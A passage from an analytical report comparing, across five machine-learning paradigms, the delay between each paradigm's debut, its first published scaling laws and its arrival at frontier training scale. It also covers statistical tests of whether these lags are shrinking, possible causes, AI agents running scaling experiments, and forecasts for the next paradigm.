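or a two-hundredth of the estimate for GPT-4. (Epoch AI's earlier figure of 20% was for R1 rather than R1-Zero, and came from a guess at the number of tokens generated.)

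OpenAI then raised this compute tenfold between o1 and o3. If o1 used about as much as R1-Zero, o3 would have used around 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the compute used in the largest training runs of the time.

The best candidate for arrival by this measure is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, 10 months after the debut. Khatri and colleagues describe the increase in reinforcement learning compute from Grok 3 to Grok 4 as similar to that from o1 to o3. xAI described Grok 4's reinforcement learning as being at "pretraining scale" but gave no operation count, so this date is much less certain than the others.

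The gaps are as follows, in months.

| What has to reach the frontier | First model | Frontier lag | Gap, OpenAI's trend plot | Gap, Tan's fitted law | Gap, Khatri's fitted law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning performance | o1-preview | 0 | 0 | +12.5 | +13 |
| Total compute, with a known base model | Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 7 | −7 | +5.5 | +6 |
| Reinforcement learning compute | Grok 4 | 10 | −10 | +2.5 | +3 |

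If *IsoCompute Playbook* counts as an allocation law, its gap is +18 months by performance and +8 by reinforcement learning compute.

Only the last row could plausibly change sign. Without Grok 4, the date reinforcement learning reached the frontier has to be projected, for example from the growth rates that Epoch AI considered. If reinforcement learning compute grew tenfold every four months from DeepSeek's level in January 2025, while the overall frontier grew fourfold a year from 10²⁶ FLOP, the two would have met between December 2025 and April 2026, depending on which estimate of DeepSeek's compute is right. Tan's law would then have come first by about three to seven months. But the tenfold rate comes from a single jump, from o1 to o3, and no developer has published figures that would confirm it.

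## The five lags side by side, and whether they are shrinking

Reasoning models, the newest of the five paradigms, had a fitted scaling law about a year after their debut, while mixture-of-experts models, the oldest, had one only after five years. The other three cases also lean towards shorter lags for newer paradigms. This trend is only weak evidence that researchers are getting faster, because there are just five cases and a recent paradigm hasn't existed long enough to have a long lag.

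### The comparison

The table lists the paradigms in order of debut, with lags in months. The gaps use the overall frontier, and a positive gap means frontier-scale training came before the scaling law.

| Paradigm | Debut | Lag to fitted law | Lag to allocation law | Frontier lag, field (best systems) | Frontier lag, overall | Gap, fitted law | Gap, allocation law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
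| Mixture-of-experts | January 2017 | 61 | 85 | 0 | 59 | +2 | +26 |
| Transformers | June 2017 | 27 | 31 | 0 | 28 | −1 | +3 |
| Diffusion | June 2020 | 46 | 52 | 22 | more than 77 | −31 or lower | −25 or lower |
| Vision transformers | October 2020 | 8 | 31 | 0 | 28 | −20 | +3 |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | September 2024 | 12.5 | 18 | 0 | 0 to 10 | +2.5 to +12.5 | +8 to +18 |

Mixture-of-experts models reached the overall frontier at about the same time as their fitted law was published and two years before their allocation law. Transformers entered the top ten within a few months of both laws, though both laws were public before GPT-3. Diffusion models led image generation two years before they had a fitted law, but no diffusion model is known to have entered the overall top ten since. Vision transformers had a fitted law long before they came near the overall frontier, but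 their allocation law came shortly after they did. Reasoning models reached the overall frontier before they had either kind of law.

The transformer is the clearest case of a law guiding a scale-up, because OpenAI cited its own scaling study as a reason for GPT-3's design. The developers of the largest vision transformer could at least see from a published curve that a bigger model should do better. For mixture-of-experts and reasoning, the law came too late to guide the first frontier models, unless their developers had a private one. For diffusion, whether the law came in time depends on which rule is used.

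The field column is less informative than it looks, because a system counts as a debut only if it comes close to the best existing methods. A frontier lag of zero is therefore almost guaranteed by definition. By that rule, the fitted law came late in all five cases.

Some of the overall dates are uncertain. Epoch AI puts RoBERTa Large, a transformer from July 2019, at 8.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, about the same as Megatron-LM. If either made the top ten, the transformer's fitted law came slightly after transformers reached the frontier rather than slightly before. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) sorted models into regular and large-scale ones in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, and conceded that Megatron-LM and Switch Transformer could reasonably go in either group. GShard is easier to rule out as an early frontier model. *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*,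 a LessWrong post, estimates that training its 600-billion-parameter version took 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a tenth of T5-11B's compute.

For reasoning, total compute now gives a firmer date than the Nvidia model did. Epoch AI's *Compute-intensive models* lists Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025 with a reasoning mode, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is over 20 times the estimate for GPT-4, so the frontier lag is at most 5 months by this measure. The 10-month lag in the table is based on Grok 4 and a stricter test that counts only reinforcement learning compute.

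The 18-month allocation lag for reasoning is the most doubtful entry. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, divided a sampling budget among attempts per problem, problems per batch, and updates to the model. Their experiments took about 120,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips. The best number of attempts per problem rose with the budget and then levelled off. In one set of experiments, 512 attempts remained best even when the team tried up to 2,048.

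This rule leaves out model size and measures the budget in attempts rather than FLOP. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) had asked which model size is best for a fixed compute budget. They found that a 32-billion-parameter model beat a 72-billion-parameter one at first, because the smaller model could be trained for more steps with the same compute, but they gave no formula for the best size.

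### The rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation measures whether two quantities tend to rise or fall together, using only their order. It runs from −1 to 1, and −1 would mean that each paradigm had a shorter lag than every paradigm before it. The calculation starts with ranking the five cases by debut date and by lag, then squaring the difference d between each case's two ranks.

| Paradigm | Debut rank | Fitted-law lag rank | d² | Allocation-law lag rank | d² |
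|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts | 1 | 5 | 16 | 5 | 16 |
| Transformers | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Diffusion | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Vision transformers | 4 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 5 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 16 |
| Sum | | | 36 | | 38 |

With n cases, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

With five cases, the denominator is 120, so the results are 1 − 216/120 = −0.8 for fitted laws and 1 − 228/120 = −0.9 for allocation laws.

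Chance could produce correlations this strong fairly easily. Five lags can fall in 120 orders, all equally likely if the debut date makes no difference. Sixteen of these orders give a correlation of at least 0.8 in either direction, so the two-sided p-value for fitted laws is 16/120, or 0.13. For allocation laws it is 10/120, or 0.08. With five cases, only a perfect ordering gives a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05.

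The allocation figure also depends on a near tie. Transformers and vision transformers both have a lag of 31 months, and their lags differ by less than two weeks when calculated from exact dates. If the vision transformer's rule had come out two weeks later, the correlation would be −0.7 and the p-value 0.23.

Some reasonable changes to the dating rules have similar effects. The p-values are in brackets.

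| Change | Fitted laws | Allocation laws |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.8 (0.13) | −0.9 (0.08) |
| The dashed line in diffusion's 2021 trend plot counts as a fitted law | −0.7 (0.23) | −0.9 (0.08) |
| Mixture-of-experts dates from GShard, June 2020 | −0.8 (0.13) | −0.7 (0.23) |
| Diffusion dates from March 2015 | −0.9 (0.08) | −1.0 (0.02) |

The correlation in the last row needs more caution than one between two separate measurements, because each lag is measured from the debut date it is compared with. When diffusion is dated from the original idea, the allocation lags shrink in perfect order, with a p-value well under 0.05. But the earlier date makes the paradigm 63 months older and, because the law's date doesn't change, also makes the lag 63 months longer. Any error that puts a debut too early shifts both in the same way, which pushes the data toward a shrinking trend that may not exist.

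Four of the five first allocation laws came out between May 2023 and March 2026, while the paradigms' debuts are spread over nearly eight years. When laws for old and new paradigms come out at around the same time, the older paradigms automatically have longer lags.

The newest case, reasoning, can determine the allocation correlation almost by itself. Without the doubtful reasoning rule, the correlation for the remaining four cases is −0.8, with a p-value of 0.33. A full reasoning rule that covers model size could still appear soon, which would keep the correlation at −0.9, but if it took longer than the 85 months that mixture-of-experts needed, the correlation would be +0.1.

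Shorter lags wouldn't necessarily give outsiders more warning, because paradigms may also be reaching the frontier sooner. The time between a scaling law appearing and its paradigm reaching the overall frontier is barely correlated with the paradigm's debut date (about +0.1 for fitted laws and −0.2 for allocation laws).

### Lags too long to see yet

Reinforcement learning for reasoning debuted in September 2024, so any lag observed by December 2026 can be at most 27 months. A five-year lag, like that of mixture-of-experts, would not be visible until 2029. The data can therefore include long lags for old paradigms but not for recent ones, a problem statisticians call truncation. This makes lags appear to shrink over time even if they haven't.

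The longest lag each paradigm could have had by December 2026, given below in months, shows how strong the effect is.

| Paradigm | Longest visible lag | Actual allocation lag |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts | 118 | 85 |
| Transformers | 114 | 31 |
| Diffusion | 77 | 52 |
| Vision transformers | 73 | 31 |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 27 | 18 |

This version of the test shuffles the five lags among the paradigms, as the ordinary test does, but excludes arrangements that nobody could have observed yet. Reasoning must keep its 18-month lag, because the other four are all longer than the 27 months observed so far for reasoning. The 85-month lag can go only to mixture-of-experts or transformers. The other three lags can fill the remaining places in any order, which leaves 2 × 6 = 12 of the 120 possible arrangements.

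All 12 have a negative correlation, ranging from −0.3 to −1.0 and averaging −0.7. Someone who looked at these five paradigms in December 2026 should therefore expect a correlation of around −0.7 even if lags had nothing to do with debut dates. Four of the 12 are at least as negative as the actual −0.9, so the one-sided p-value rises from 0.04 to 0.33.

For fitted laws the distortion is milder. Reasoning could have had either of the two shortest lags. The next shortest, the transformer's 27.5 months, is about three weeks too long. The other four lags could belong to the other four paradigms in any order, which gives 48 possible arrangements with an average correlation of about −0.4. Eight of them have a correlation of −0.8 or lower, so the one-sided p-value rises from 0.07 to 0.17.

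This correction may go too far, because it assumes reasoning would have been left out of the table if it had no law. Such a prominent paradigm would have been included anyway, with a lag of "more than 27 months". Its laws appeared within 27 months, which is some evidence of speed, since none of the four older paradigms had an allocation law that soon after its debut. Still, if debut dates made no difference, the newest of five paradigms would have the shortest lag one time in five.

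### Paradigms missing from the table

All five paradigms succeeded, but some successes are recognised only years later. In April 2019, 27 months after its debut, mixture-of-experts was in the middle of its quiet period, and someone compiling this table then would probably have left it out. If a method from 2024 is equally obscure now and developers scale it up in 2029, it is missing from the table for the same reason, and its lag will probably be long. The recent paradigms in the table are the ones that took off quickly, which also attracts people to study how a method scales.

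The obvious databases for finding more cases have a similar bias. Epoch AI aims to cover models that set records, gathered over 1,000 citations or attracted a million monthly users. Its dataset started from one by Sevilla and colleagues, who had to choose models from 2020 onward subjectively because it was too early to judge their importance by the usual criteria. They also warn that less data is available on closed commercial systems.

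If a scaling study shows that a design improves too slowly, developers may never build a large version. The design would then have a scaling law but no frontier date. The table includes no such case, so it may overstate how often frontier training comes before the law.

Diffusion language models are the closest candidate for a sixth paradigm. They had an allocation law on the day they debuted in May 2023, and none with published compute has come near the overall frontier since. Including them makes the allocation correlation −0.89, with an ordinary p-value of 0.03. A broader sample therefore wouldn't necessarily weaken the trend, and adding a single case is enough to bring the p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold.

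A fair test would start with a list of paradigms chosen by what was known at their debut, such as whether they matched an existing method on a standard task, and would include those that later failed. Two people would date each debut and law without seeing each other's dates. The test would then give every paradigm the same amount of time, for example by checking whether it had a fitted law within 24 months. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, could also make use of the incomplete lags. Disputed dates could be varied at random, as Sevilla and colleagues did with uncertain compute estimates. They multiplied each estimate by a random factor between a half and two, refitted their trends a thousand times, and reported the spread.

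The two newest paradigms had a fitted law within the test's 24 months, and the three oldest did not. That split would occur by chance one time in ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 60% in the share of paradigms that meet the test, a researcher would need about 23 older and 23 newer ones. There probably haven't been that many paradigms on the scale of the transformer, so the list would have to include much smaller innovations.

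### Time to a law that held up

The first scaling law for a paradigm is often not the one worth using, so a second measure is how long it took for a law to appear whose main recommendation held up in later work. Three of the paradigms have a revised law that can be used to date this. In the table, C is compute, and the last two columns are in months.

| Paradigm | First rule | Revision | First rule to revision | Debut to revision |
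|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | Best model size grows as C^0.73 | It grows as about C^0.50 | 26 | 57 |
| Mixture-of-experts | The advantage fades as models grow | It increases if the data grow too | 24 | 85 |
| Diffusion | Best model size grows as C^0.57 | It grows as C^0.50 | 22 | 74 |

The mixture-of-experts row starts from an earlier fitted law, because the first allocation law was itself the correction. The correction's main conclusion has held up, although later studies disagree with it about the best expert size. Diffusion's revision is only four months old and could still change.

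By this measure, the wait was about five to seven years in all three cases, and it was longer for diffusion, the newest, than for transformers. Each revision came about two years after the first rule, which is a close match but based on only three cases.

All three first rules gave too little weight to data. Kaplan and colleagues and Liang and colleagues both recommended putting most of any new compute into the model, and the first mixture-of-experts law kept the amount of data fixed while the models grew. If compute rises a thousandfold, the transformer rule makes the model grow about 4.9 times too much, and the diffusion rule 1.6 times too much. Chickering and colleagues still warn that the diffusion rule would leave frontier-scale models systematically undertrained.

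Liang and colleagues acknowledged that their training settings might not be the best, but expected this to affect mainly the constants in front of the power laws, not the trends. In later experiments by Ge and colleagues, using a single learning rate made the slope steeper, which suggests that poor settings can also change the exponent. Video is an exception to the common direction, because the 2026 estimates of its exponent are higher than the one in *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers*. That first rule may therefore have made the models too small.

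The scaling laws for vision transformers and reasoning have not had a comparable revision. The vision transformer's allocation law has stood for three and a half years, perhaps because few people have tried to replace it. The reasoning laws were at most 15 months old in December 2026, and all three revisions in the table took longer than that.

A stricter standard for scaling laws would make the transformer's lag even longer. Zheng and colleagues argue that a scaling law's main value is prediction, and they criticise the 2020 and 2022 language studies for not checking their fitted laws on larger runs. This criticism is a little harsh on the 2022 study, since DeepMind trained Chinchilla at a much larger budget to test its choice of model size. Zheng and colleagues credit DeepSeek with addressing performance, allocation and training settings together and testing the predictions at larger scale.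 DeepSeek published that work in January 2024, 79 months after the transformer's debut.

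## Why some laws came quickly and others took years

The first fitted scaling law took 8 months to appear for vision transformers and 61 months for mixture-of-experts. The cost of training runs poorly explains the differences in timing across the five cases.

### The cost of the experiments

If only a few companies can afford to train dozens of models for a study, a scaling law won't appear until one of them wants it and is willing to publish it. These studies can be expensive. *SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from the public results of past scaling experiments. Just two of its 14 sources report 1.09 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute, about a third of what GPT-3 used.

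Mixture-of-experts fits this explanation. Clark's team trained 28 models at its largest base size, one ordinary and 27 with experts, on 130 billion tokens each. By the usual approximation, training those models alone took about 2.8 × 10²² FLOP, nearly as much as T5-11B. Few groups could have used that much compute when the paradigm appeared in 2017.

Compute requirements explain the timing least well for diffusion. Liang's team used six compute budgets, the largest of them 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Even with 20 models at every budget, the runs would have taken less than 7.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about a month on a single H100 chip at 30% of its peak speed. On the older chip that OpenAI used for ImageGPT in 2020, they would have taken about 220 chip-days, less than a tenth of what ImageGPT took. Many groups could have afforded these runs years before October 2024. Reasoning is the opposite case, since Khatri's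 study used over 400,000 GPU-hours, probably more than the work behind any other first law here, but came out after only 13 months.

### A smooth measure of success

A curve is easier to fit if the metric changes smoothly and gives consistent results when repeated, as loss usually does. The FID score for generated images is less reliable, and *The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) measures by how much.

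One study trained 25 copies of an image model, changing only the random seed, the number that determines every random choice in training. It then generated ten sets of pictures from each copy. The 250 FID scores ranged from 33.59 to 35.69. Retraining the model moved the score 3.2 times as much as generating new pictures from the same model, so the usual practice of testing one model several times misses most of the randomness. The largest source of randomness was the noise that diffusion training adds to its examples, followed by the model's starting parameters and the order of the data.

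Across four model sizes, the standard deviation between seeds stayed at around 1–2% of the score throughout training, so more compute did little to reduce it. A lucky seed could reach a given FID with as little as half the compute of an unlucky one. Tuning the guidance scale separately for each copy and set of pictures roughly halved the spread, but it also changed which seeds scored best.

Noise of this size makes one kind of law harder to fit precisely but barely affects another. Suppose a team trains five models at each of six budgets spread evenly over Liang's range. Each model is twice the size of the one before, and the middle one is the best size. Suppose also that halving or doubling the best size makes FID 1% worse. With seed noise of 1.3%, the standard errors are roughly as follows.

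| Quantity | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Exponent for how FID falls with compute | 0.004 |
| Best model size at one budget | 15% |
| Exponent for how the best size grows with compute | 0.04 |

The first error is small because FID changes a lot between budgets. The last is about ten times larger because the models compared at each budget are nearly equally good. It would be hard to distinguish Liang's exponent of 0.57 from Chickering's 0.50 using FID alone. Randomness in FID could therefore have delayed an allocation law for images, but it can't explain why a simple fitted law took 46 months. Diffusion researchers could also have fitted the law to the loss from the start, which is smoother than FID.

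Pass rates are also noisy, but this is easier to fix. One attempt at each of 30 exam problems can give a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Khatri's team used 1,000 problems with 16 attempts each, which reduces it to at most 0.4 points. Here too, repeating the training mattered more than repeating the test, because the ceiling varied by about 2 points between training runs.

Mixture-of-experts is the clearest counterexample to the idea that a smooth loss makes scaling laws come quickly. Its developers could use the same smooth loss as everyone else who trained language models, but its scaling law took the longest to appear.

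### A recipe that works at every size

Extra compute improves a model predictably only when nothing else limits its performance. Badly chosen settings, numerical errors, bugs and the architecture itself can all do so. In an LSTM, for example, the training signal fades as it travels back through a long passage. Attention removed much of that problem. The transformer also has shortcuts that carry information past each layer, which makes deep networks easier to train. On this view, researchers find clean scaling laws only after they remove enough of these bottlenecks.

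The best direct evidence comes from Lourie's small language models, which followed an accurate scaling law only after thorough tuning at each size. Reasoning models fit this pattern too. OpenAI didn't publish o1's training recipe, so outsiders had no well-tested one until DeepSeek's report on R1 in January 2025. Tan's scaling law came eight months later, about as long as the law for vision transformers took after their debut. Khatri's team still had to fix an arithmetic mismatch that had been lowering the performance ceiling.

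Hestness's team found good power laws with LSTMs in 2017, so the strong version of this account is wrong. A network with a serious bottleneck can have a clean curve over a limited range, but the curve may be less steep, as Gundlach's team later found for LSTMs. New bottlenecks can also appear beyond the range of the fit. For example, the change to attention that stabilised ViT-22B does little to lower the loss of small models.

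Diffusion again fits this explanation poorly, because Nichol and Dhariwal's recipe already gave a nearly straight line in February 2021, more than three years before the first clear fitted law.

### A method to copy

Kaplan's study in January 2020 showed other researchers what to plot, and Hoffmann's in March 2022 gave them the isoFLOP method. Shazeer's team had neither to work from in 2017. Vision transformers debuted after Kaplan's study, and Zhai's team published a scaling law for them within eight months.

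One way to gauge the effect is to measure the time to the first allocation law from the date when both the paradigm and Hoffmann's method were public. The table gives this time in months.

| Paradigm | From the debut | From the debut or Hoffmann's study, whichever came later |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts | 85 | 23 |
| Diffusion | 52 | 31 |
| Vision transformers | 31 | 14 |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 18 | 18 |

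Transformers are excluded because the method came from studying them. For the other four, the longest lag is nearly five times the shortest when counted from the debut, but only about twice the shortest when counted from the later starting point. Anything else that changed around 2022, such as cheaper computing or the rush of money into AI, would produce the same pattern. Diffusion is again hard to explain, because it debuted after Kaplan's study and its allocation law took 31 months even with Hoffmann's method available.

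A borrowed method also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) warns that even the equation's form may depend on the architecture and the range of sizes, so researchers still have to run the experiments. They can also copy mistakes, as when Liang's team used one learning rate for every model size, much as Kaplan's team had used one schedule.

### The number of things to vary

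Mixture-of-experts models are harder to study than ordinary transformers because they have more variables to test, and their scaling laws took the longest to appear. Testing five model sizes with five amounts of data takes 25 runs. Adding five choices for the number of experts raises that to 125, and adding five expert sizes raises it to 625.

But researchers don't have to vary everything. Clark's team kept the amount of data fixed, which made the study manageable but probably led to its mistaken conclusion that the advantage would fade. A clever design can also avoid testing every combination. Alabdulmohsin's team fitted depth, width and feed-forward size with 115 experiments.

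Reasoning has at least as many variables as mixture-of-experts, including the base model, the problems, the number of attempts at each, the batch size and the length of the answers. It still had a fitted law in about a year because Tan's and Khatri's teams held most of these variables constant. Extra variables therefore seem to limit what the first law covers more than they delay it.

### How many researchers cared

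Mixture-of-experts received little attention for about three years, whereas vision transformers and reasoning models attracted it immediately. Of the six explanations, this difference in attention best matches the order of the lags.

Hindsight is also most likely to bias judgments of how exciting a paradigm was, because people remember the paradigms they studied as exciting. A fairer measure would be the number of papers that built on each paradigm in the year after its debut, counted by someone who didn't know how long its scaling laws took to appear.

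Interest alone can't explain the timing for diffusion models either. Image generation was one of the busiest areas in AI after DALL-E 2 came out in April 2022, but the first clear fitted law took another two years. Perhaps image developers had less use for one. Image models were much cheaper than the largest language models, so a developer could try several sizes and keep the best. This is a guess, but it would explain why the allocation law for diffusion was among the slowest to appear even though it was the cheapest to produce.

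### What developers knew before they published

Secrecy is different from the six explanations above because it delays publication without delaying the discovery.

GPT-4 is the best-documented case. Its technical report gives the form of the law that OpenAI used to predict the loss:

L = a × C^b + c

According to the system card published with the report, training finished in August 2022. OpenAI made the forecast early in that run, so it had a working law at least seven months before it announced GPT-4 in March 2023. It also used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems. OpenAI withheld technical details, citing competition and safety. Without the constants, the published forecast counts only as a trend plot, like those released with o1.

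Delays can be shorter. Kaplan's team seems to have finished its work about four months before publishing it.

Developers still withhold this kind of information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A good scaling law for a new paradigm fits that description, but METR didn't say whether the redacted material included one.

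A developer can have a scaling law before publishing it, so the public lag is an upper limit on how long after a paradigm's debut the first developer had a law. The actual lag could even be negative, because a company can work out its law before it reveals the paradigm. The limit holds only if both lags are measured from the public debut. If a company keeps a paradigm secret for 12 months and its law for 3, it took nine months longer to get from a working model to a law than the public dates suggest.

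Secrecy also affects the gap between the scaling law and frontier scale. OpenAI may well have had its own scaling law for reasoning before it released o1-preview. If so, only outsiders saw a frontier model before they saw the law.

### AI systems that run the experiments

AI can already do part of this work. *Symbolic regression* searches for an equation that fits data without choosing its form in advance. *Symbolic Regression with a Learned Concept Library* (2024) applied it to language models' results on a large collection of tests and found a scaling law that no human had proposed. Meng and colleagues report that by 2026, an AI agent given finished experiments had extrapolated better than established human-made laws on the eight problems in the first version of their benchmark.

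The second version tests whether agents can also choose the experiments. Meng and colleagues selected 30 problems on which a standard power law does badly and gave them to eight AI systems. In one setting, the agents received all the small-scale results, while in the other they saw only a price list and had to buy results before predicting larger runs. The score is R², where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

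| | All results supplied | Agent buys results |
|---|---|---|
| Median R² of the eight systems | 0.72 to 0.75 | 0.24 to 0.57 |
| Runs with R² of zero or less, or no score | 11% | 32% |
| Runs with R² above 0.9 | 19% | 8% |

The standard power law scored 0.46 when given all the results. Agents that bought every experiment did about as well as agents that were given all the results, so the other agents scored lower because of the experiments they chose. They preferred cheap experiments on small models, where two different laws can agree even though their forecasts for large models are very different. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a median score of 0.57, and typically spent 4% of what all the experiments would cost.

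This test is hard because the team deliberately chose problems where the usual equation fails. It is easier in another way, because the agents only retrieved results from old experiments that humans had already designed and tuned, so they never had to find a stable recipe. The test also had no human comparison, and experts might have struggled too.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as training a language model or selecting its data. Each participant designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent did the programming. The budget was 40 hours on one H100 chip. The best expert attempt used 2.3 times as much compute as Claude Opus 5.5 needed to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Claude Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth of the experts' average.

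The results don't necessarily conflict. A participant in TasteVal gets a score after each submission and can adjust, whereas a scaling law has to predict the performance of models that nobody has trained yet. Jaffe and Sherburn also note that they chose problems with quick feedback. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, ignoring compute, has doubled only about every 15 months.

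Reports from inside the companies are consistent with this but harder to interpret. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, its researchers who run experiments each ran more of them in August than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI's compute had also grown, which may explain some of the increase. In November OpenAI published a second report under the same main title. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimated in that report that agents' unaided success rate on research tasks that take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. Researchers had changed which tasks they delegated, so the agents themselves may have improved less than these figures suggest.

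Agents are better at some parts of a scaling study than others. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for running finished models. The success rate on checks is encouraging, since watching dozens of small runs for trouble is a large part of any sweep. The failure rate on coding tasks may matter more for reasoning studies, which also depend on software for generating answers quickly.

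Faster experiments shorten only part of the lag. Suppose a law takes 12 months to appear, with 6 spent on experiments and 6 on noticing the paradigm, getting its recipe to work and writing up the results. Making the experiments 2.3 times faster cuts the total to 8.6 months, and making them instantaneous still leaves 6 months. AI may also speed up the rest, but none of these studies measured the time from a paradigm's debut to its first law.

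Cheaper research also doesn't make a company more willing to publish. OpenAI says it will keep reporting on its progress while protecting proprietary information, and a scaling law that helps it choose its next model is worth protecting. The private lag could therefore shrink while the public lag stays the same. The public lag is most likely to shrink if outsiders can use similar agents, because they could then study a neglected paradigm without first persuading many colleagues to care about it. That might have helped mixture-of-experts in 2018.

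### Which explanations the five cases can separate

The table shows which advantages each paradigm had, judged mostly by conditions at its debut. Cost is judged from the published studies. Lags are the number of months until the first fitted law.

| Paradigm | Lag | Cheap experiments | Smooth measure | Stable recipe | Method to copy | Few variables | Strong interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
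| Vision transformers | 8 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 12.5 | No | Partly | Not public | Yes | No | Yes |
| Transformers | 27 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Diffusion | 46 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Mixture-of-experts | 61 | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Cost alone doesn't explain the order in which the five laws appeared, since the two quickest came from expensive studies and diffusion's came slowly even though the study was cheap. Diffusion also had a method to copy, so having one isn't enough to get a law quickly. A paradigm with many variables can still get a law quickly if researchers fix most of them.

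Comparing the five paradigms can't show what slowed mixture-of-experts, which lacked every advantage except a smooth measure. It also can't separate the effect of having a method to copy from the general growth of AI research after 2020. Strong interest matches the lags best, but a yes-or-no feature shared by two or three of the five paradigms has a one in ten chance of matching them perfectly by luck. If six such features were independent, at least one would match perfectly 47% of the time (1 − 0.9⁶).

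Comparing two uses of the same paradigm removes some of these differences. The debut paper for text diffusion models included an allocation law, while image diffusion models took 52 months to get one. Counted from Hoffmann's study, the text law still came sooner, after 14 months rather than 31. But text researchers already judged models by their loss and were used to publishing scaling laws, so the comparison doesn't show which of these made the difference.

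## Estimating the delay for the next paradigm and forecasting before its law exists

If the next paradigm resembles the past five, its first fitted scaling law will probably appear between eight months and five years after its debut. Until then, forecasters have to use substitutes, all of which have serious weaknesses.

### A range from five cases

The simplest estimate uses only the order of the lags. If the next lag comes from the same distribution as the past five, it is equally likely to rank anywhere from shortest to longest among the six, whatever the shape of the distribution.

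| Chance | Fitted law | Allocation law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | Under 8 months | Under 18 months |
| 4 in 6 | 8 to 61 months | 18 to 85 months |
| 1 in 6 | Over 61 months | Over 85 months |

A fitted law has an even chance of appearing within 27 months, and an allocation law within 31 months. These figures are the median delays in the two sets.

When a paradigm debuts, there is a 1 in 3 chance that a fitted law will take more than 46 months to appear. If none has appeared after 27 months, that chance rises to 2 in 3, because only the three longest places remain.

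We can similarly estimate the chance that the next paradigm will reach the overall frontier before each kind of scaling law appears. If something has happened in k of n cases, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that it happens next time at (k + 1)/(n + 2). The allocation law came after the paradigm reached the frontier in four of the five cases, which gives 5/7, or 71%. The fitted law came after in two, which gives 3/7, or 43%. Transformers were a near tie, and counting them the other way would raise the second figure to 57%.

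### Adjusting the range

The data leave out recent paradigms whose scaling laws have not yet appeared, so they undercount long waits, and the chance of a wait longer than any so far is probably higher than 1 in 6. The range also covers only public laws, which will take longer to appear if companies become more secretive.

If the next paradigm starts inside a frontier lab, reasoning is the best precedent. The first reasoning model was at the frontier on release, so outsiders should expect the next paradigm's scaling law to appear after the paradigm has reached the frontier. Reasoning's short lag depended on DeepSeek's open recipe, which came out eight months before Tan's law. If nobody had published a recipe for a year, the same eight months of work would have produced a law at 20 months. A forecaster should therefore watch for the first open recipe and estimate the remaining delay from its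 release.

### Borrowed laws and unfinished runs

A scaling law borrowed from an earlier paradigm supplies some numbers, but they can be wrong. Sizing an image diffusion model by the language-model rule makes it about three times too large, and the laws for game-playing agents couldn't predict a reasoning model's score. The borrowed law doesn't show how large its error is, so measuring the error takes training runs in the new paradigm, which is also how work on a new law starts.

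A developer can also fit a curve to the first part of a training run and extend it. For reasoning models, this worked fairly well up to about twice the compute already spent, but longer forecasts depend heavily on whether the fitted curve has a ceiling. The method covers one model and one set of training problems, so it can't show what a larger model would do. Outsiders rarely see results from an unfinished run.

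*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) tries to avoid choosing an equation in advance by giving a forecasting model richer information than compute or loss alone. That could help with a new paradigm, where nobody knows the right equation, but a model that learned from older systems may apply their patterns even where they don't hold.

### A benchmark trend that broke

Anyone can extrapolate published test scores without knowing how a developer trained its models, but the results can be badly wrong, as they were with reasoning models.

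The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The table extends the slower rate from June 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the index.

| Date | Leading model | Extrapolated score | Actual score |
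|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 131 | 137 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 135 | 147 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 137 | 150 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 139 | 155 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 142 | 162 |

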